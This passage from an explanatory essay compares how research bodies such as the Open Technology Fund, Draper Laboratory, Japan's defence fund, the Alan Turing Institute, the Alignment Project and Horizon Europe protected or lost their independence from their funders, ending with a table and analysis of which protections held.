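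- **March 2025:** The agency withdrew its letter on the morning of the first hearing, then paid OTF for March.
- **April to June 2025:** It told the court that the grant was in force again but paid nothing.
- **June 2025:** Judge Royce Lamberth ordered it to pay what it owed and to keep paying each month until September.
- **November 2025:** He had to issue another order, this time covering money for fiscal 2025.
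- **March 2026:** He ruled for OTF on the whole case.
- **July 2026:** OTF confirmed that it had received its money for fiscal 2025, almost ten months after that year had ended.

The dates come from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Open Technology Fund v. Lake*. The agency mainly argued that OTF had sued in the wrong court. It never really disputed that OTF was entitled to the money, and Lamberth called the agency's assurances about the grant, "to put it mildly, insincere".

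The delay did a lot of damage because OTF received 98% of its funding from the one agency. To stay open without that money, it had to shut down services for about 7 million of its 45 million users each month, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Order* (2025). At that rate, it would have lost all of them in less than seven months. The payments in dispute from April to September came to only $4.2 million, so withholding a fairly small sum could have closed the service.

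The law therefore protected OTF, though slowly. It also limits what OTF can work on, since Congress told the fund to work on censorship by "authoritarian governments" and to help maintain the US government's technological advantage. Some of OTF's tools may also protect Americans from their own government, but the fund could not easily make that its purpose.

### MIT moves a laboratory off its books

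In the late 1960s, students and staff at MIT wanted to separate the university from military research altogether. Their main target was the Instrumentation Laboratory, which designed guidance systems for missiles as well as for the Apollo spacecraft. Its founder, Charles Stark Draper, saw no reason to give up the military work.

MIT first tried to change the research. A 22-member panel recommended keeping the Instrumentation Laboratory and Lincoln Laboratory (the latter would evaluate SPAR much later), but shifting both towards civilian and social problems. The faculty voted for this in October 1969. According to The Harvard Crimson (1969), MIT's president warned that there might not be enough money for the change, in which case the university might have to cut its ties with the laboratories. In The Harvard Crimson's *M. I. T. Lab Head Draper Retires Following Shift in Research Policy* (1969),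 Draper said he had no objection to a laboratory for urban problems, but asked why MIT should "tear down what we've already built up".

A committee was also supposed to screen military projects one at a time. Time's *Universities* explains why this was difficult. All the members agreed that work on the Poseidon missile had gone beyond basic research and did not belong at a university, but they split over a vertical-takeoff aircraft. Most thought it could carry passengers between cities, while the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that its main use would be to repress uprisings in poor countries. A committee judging encrypted search or interpretability research would probably split in the same way, because the purpose of such research depends so much on who uses the result.

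MIT kept Lincoln Laboratory but spun off Draper Laboratory, which became an independent nonprofit on 1 July 1973. The split met the demand that MIT stop running the laboratory, but it did not make the research any less military. Wiltshire reports in *Draper Lab Retains MIT Connection* that nuclear guidance systems still dominated the laboratory's work in 1980, and that many MIT scholars kept up their connections with it. The laboratory later employed about 1,400 people, down from a peak of 2,000 under MIT.

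If anything, the protesters lost influence, because MIT's faculty could no longer vote on the laboratory's work once MIT stopped owning it. The Defense Department kept funding the laboratory as before.

### Free publication was not enough for Japanese scientists

Japanese scientists stayed away from military research for decades after the Second World War. In fiscal 2015 the Defense Ministry's technology agency set up a fund to attract them back, supporting basic research on technologies with both civil and military uses. The fund started with ¥300 million (about $2.7 million), according to The Japan Times (2017).

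The agency answered scientists' objections by promising not to restrict the publication of results, a stronger promise than many American researchers get. But this addressed only some of the objections. In 2017 the Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's scientists, called the programme problematic because it seemed to be aimed at developing defence equipment. The council could not ban applications, but many universities decided not to apply.

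University applications had already fallen from 58 in the first year to 23 in the second before the council spoke out. From fiscal 2018, universities submitted only about 10 a year for several years, according to Asia Education Review. In July 2022 the council largely accepted research with both civil and military uses, saying it was "unrealistic" to separate the two. Academic institutions submitted 44 applications in fiscal 2024 and a record 123 of the 340 in 2025, AcademicJobs reported.

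Judging by these numbers, the right to publish seems to have mattered less to universities than what their colleagues thought was acceptable. The agency's promise did not bring them back, but applications rose sharply after the council changed its position. Regional tensions also made defence research seem more urgent, and the programme now offers up to ¥2 billion for a project of up to five years, so the council may have been following opinion as much as leading it.

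For a few years, though, the universities' refusal was quite effective. The agency could not force them to take the money, and they had other funders. The universities had to act together, because a boycott by one would mostly have helped its rivals.

Japan's government plans to set up bases outside universities by fiscal 2030, where researchers from universities and companies would do defence-related work, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt to Work with Industries, Academia on Dual-Use Tech* (2026). This may spare universities another argument about whether military research belongs on campus. As MIT's experience shows, it may also leave academics with less say over the research.

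### Ministers and the Alan Turing Institute

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI and data science, is a charity with its own trustees. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, wrote to its chair, Doug Gurr. According to Civil Society's *Commission assesses restructure concerns at Alan Turing Institute* (2025), he told the institute to carry out more reforms and put defence, national security and "sovereign capabilities" first, and threatened to withdraw its £100 million of government funding if it did not.

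Staff complained to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. They warned that the institute might collapse and accused its leaders of misusing public funds and creating a toxic workplace. The regulator began assessing the complaint, but the institute had already started doing what Kyle asked. The BBC's *UK's Turing AI Institute responds to staff anger about defence focus* reports that Gurr promised to "step up at a time of national need" and set up a working group with government officials, though he insisted that defence should not be the institute's only focus.

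The chief executive, Jean Innes, resigned in September. Kyle left his post that month in a cabinet reshuffle, but the institute kept following the direction he had set, as Times Higher Education had predicted in *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025). It later launched a programme it described as "a clear step up" in defence and national security, Holyrood reported. Work on health and the environment continued, at least where it suited the government or the institute's private and philanthropic funders, according to The Stack.

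An elected minister is entitled to decide what public money should buy, and Kyle did not ask the institute to alter or hide any finding. His letter and the institute's other problems both contributed to the turmoil. But the institute's legal status as a charity gave it very little protection, because trustees can refuse a minister only if they find another way to pay the staff.

### A fund with many backers

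The UK's AI Security Institute, a civilian government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, runs the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems do what people intend. The fund started in 2025 with £15 million and offers researchers up to £1 million each. In its first round, it awarded more than £27 million to 60 projects in eight countries.

The AI Alignment project receives contributions from governments, companies and philanthropies, including Canada's AI safety institute, Microsoft, Anthropic and Schmidt Sciences. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, according to Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*. The fund could therefore probably survive OpenAI's departure, whereas the Open Technology Fund (OTF) nearly ran out of money when its agency stopped paying.

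The fund selects projects in two stages. It first checks applicants' eligibility and reviews short outlines of their ideas. Shortlisted applicants then write a full proposal with help from a "research sponsor", and an independent panel reviews it. But each funder also scores the proposals by its own criteria, according to fundsforNGOs, so the panel does not fully separate the funders from the choice of projects.

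This could matter if someone proposed to investigate a weakness in the models of a company that contributes to the fund. Other funders could still support the project, which is an advantage of having many. A proposal that made several funders uncomfortable, such as one on limiting what governments may do with AI, might fare worse. The fund also aims mostly to increase operator control, so researchers interested in outside control would have to show that their work helps with alignment.

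Whether researchers can publish their results will depend on the terms of each grant and on what they study. A mathematician needs nobody's permission to see the evidence for a new proof, but a team testing a company's unreleased model needs access, to which the company can attach conditions. The fund is new, and no public dispute between a backer and a researcher has yet tested its independence.

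### Europe's rule against military research

The European Union has kept its defence ministries away from most of its research money by restricting Horizon Europe, its 2021–2027 research programme, to research that focuses on civil applications. Professors with a Horizon grant therefore do not need to give their projects a military purpose to win another.

The rule still allows research that strengthens state power. Horizon's "civil security" section funds research that police forces and border guards can use. Someone worried about surveillance of citizens may find such work more troubling than research on missiles.

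European governments now want to loosen the rule, mainly because Russia's invasion of Ukraine has made them more worried about defence. In July 2025 the research commissioner, Ekaterina Zaharieva, said the whole next programme would be "open to dual use by default", meaning projects could have both civil and military applications. She told Science|Business that the division between the two was "very often artificial". The Japanese Science Council had said much the same, and MIT's panel had found the same problem when it discussed aircraft.

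The Commission has already opened one part of the present programme to small companies with defence or dual-use technology, including AI. In 2026 they can apply to the European Innovation Council for grants of up to €2.5 million and investments of up to €30 million, according to The Brussels Times' *EU innovation funding shifts gears, backs defence, dual-use tech development*.

In September 2025, national research ministers supported dual-use projects in Horizon Europe but wanted conditions on them (Agence Europe, *European ministers in favour of implementing dual-use projects in Horizon Europe programme*). Members of the European Parliament raised concerns the following month. In June 2026, the national governments agreed on a text for the 2028–2034 programme, which has a proposed budget of €175 billion. ERA Portal Austria (2026) describes it as supporting innovation with "dual-use and limited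 defence-related applications". The EUA (2026), an association of European universities, found the text better than the Commission's proposal but still worried about the programme's governance and openness. The Parliament must also agree before the text becomes law.

Allowing dual-use projects does not force anyone to do military research, and its effect will depend on how the programme's reviewers treat military value. If they ignore it, most academics may notice little change. If they give extra points for it, applicants will learn to mention it, as American academics have in their applications to the Pentagon.

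### Which protections survived

| Arrangement | Who picks the projects | Who can stop publication | Who can end the money | When the funder was unhappy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD grant | Researchers propose, DARPA approves | Nobody in practice, as the code was open | DARPA | DARPA stopped at least part of the money but denied retaliating |
| JASON | Agencies ask, JASON can decline | The agencies | The agency holding the main contract | It lost its contract in 2002 and 2019 but found new sponsors |
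| Open Technology Fund | OTF, within purposes set by law | Not at issue | Congress, though the agency can delay payment | OTF won in court after a year |
| Draper Laboratory | The laboratory and its clients | Its military clients, for secret work | Its clients | MIT, the owner, was unhappy and let it go |
| Japan's defence fund | The defence agency | The agency promised not to | The defence agency | Universities were unhappy and mostly stayed away until 2022 |
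| Alan Turing Institute | The institute, under pressure from ministers | Not at issue | Ministers | The institute moved towards defence |
| Alignment Project | An independent panel and the funders | Depends on the grant and on access | Each funder, for its own share | Not yet tested |
| Horizon Europe | The European Commission, with outside reviewers | Normally nobody | EU governments and Parliament | Governments are loosening the civil-use rule |

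Law gave the firmest protection, but only when it was specific. Congress had named OTF and the amount it should receive, so the judge had little to interpret. Congress also told the Pentagon to use JASON, but did not at first supply the money and had to step in again. A law also protects an institution only from officials who have to obey that law. The governments that wrote Horizon's civil-use rule can change it whenever they and the Parliament agree, and nobody could sue them for doing so.

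JASON kept its independence because it controlled its own appointments, but that control alone did not save its funding. If the group had accepted DARPA's three candidates, it would probably have kept its contract but lost much of its value, since the next sponsor could have demanded three more. Control of OTF's board mattered in a similar way in 2020. An official who can replace a research fund's board does not need to cut off the fund's money, because the new board can quietly change what it pays for.

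JASON's professors, OpenBSD's volunteers and Japan's universities could all refuse money from a defence agency because they had other income. The Turing's trustees could not, because they had staff to pay and relied on the government for most of their funding. AI research often needs full-time engineers and expensive computers. A body with these needs would be in a position closer to the Turing's, and would need stronger legal protection or a wider range of funders.

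Of the four approaches, a wider range of funders has the weakest record, mostly because few of these bodies had one. JASON's other sponsors paid it through DARPA, and OTF had almost no other sponsors. The Alignment Project has many sponsors, but nobody has yet put it under pressure. Tor is probably the best evidence that this approach can work, since it reduced its dependence on the US government over several years and continued to publish its code.

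An official inside a funding agency can also act as a buffer, as one at NSF did by resisting the NSA's attempt to block a cryptographer's grant. But this protection depends on one person's courage, and the next official may give in to the same pressure.

### What independence costs

Independent bodies usually find it harder to get data. OpenBSD's developers could publish whatever they liked because they worked on their own software, but they had no access to the military's networks and so could not find out whether their improvements would have stopped the 250,000 cyberattacks the military thought it faced each year. JASON's members had clearances and could examine secret weapons data, but the NNSA then decided what the public could read.

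A body that tested an agency's AI would face the same choice. If it accepted clearances and secret data but kept control of its appointments, the agency might get honest advice about its software while a court or legislature learned nothing. The body would do better to agree on narrow limits to the agency's review before it saw the data. JASON would have been better placed in 2026 if Congress had required the NNSA to publish the unclassified summary by a fixed date.

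Distance from an agency can also make research less useful. An outside team doesn't hear every day from the analysts it is trying to help, as an inside team does, so it may build something elegant that nobody wants. JASON addresses this by working on questions its sponsors ask and by keeping members for decades, so that they understand how the agencies work. Its incoming head in 2011 had been a member for 14 years, less time than most of his colleagues. This approach makes the advice more useful, but people who spend that long with the agencies, and need them to keep asking questions, may come to share their view of which questions matter. JASON also stays out of policy, so it can tell the NNSA how fast plutonium ages but not whether the country should build new weapons.
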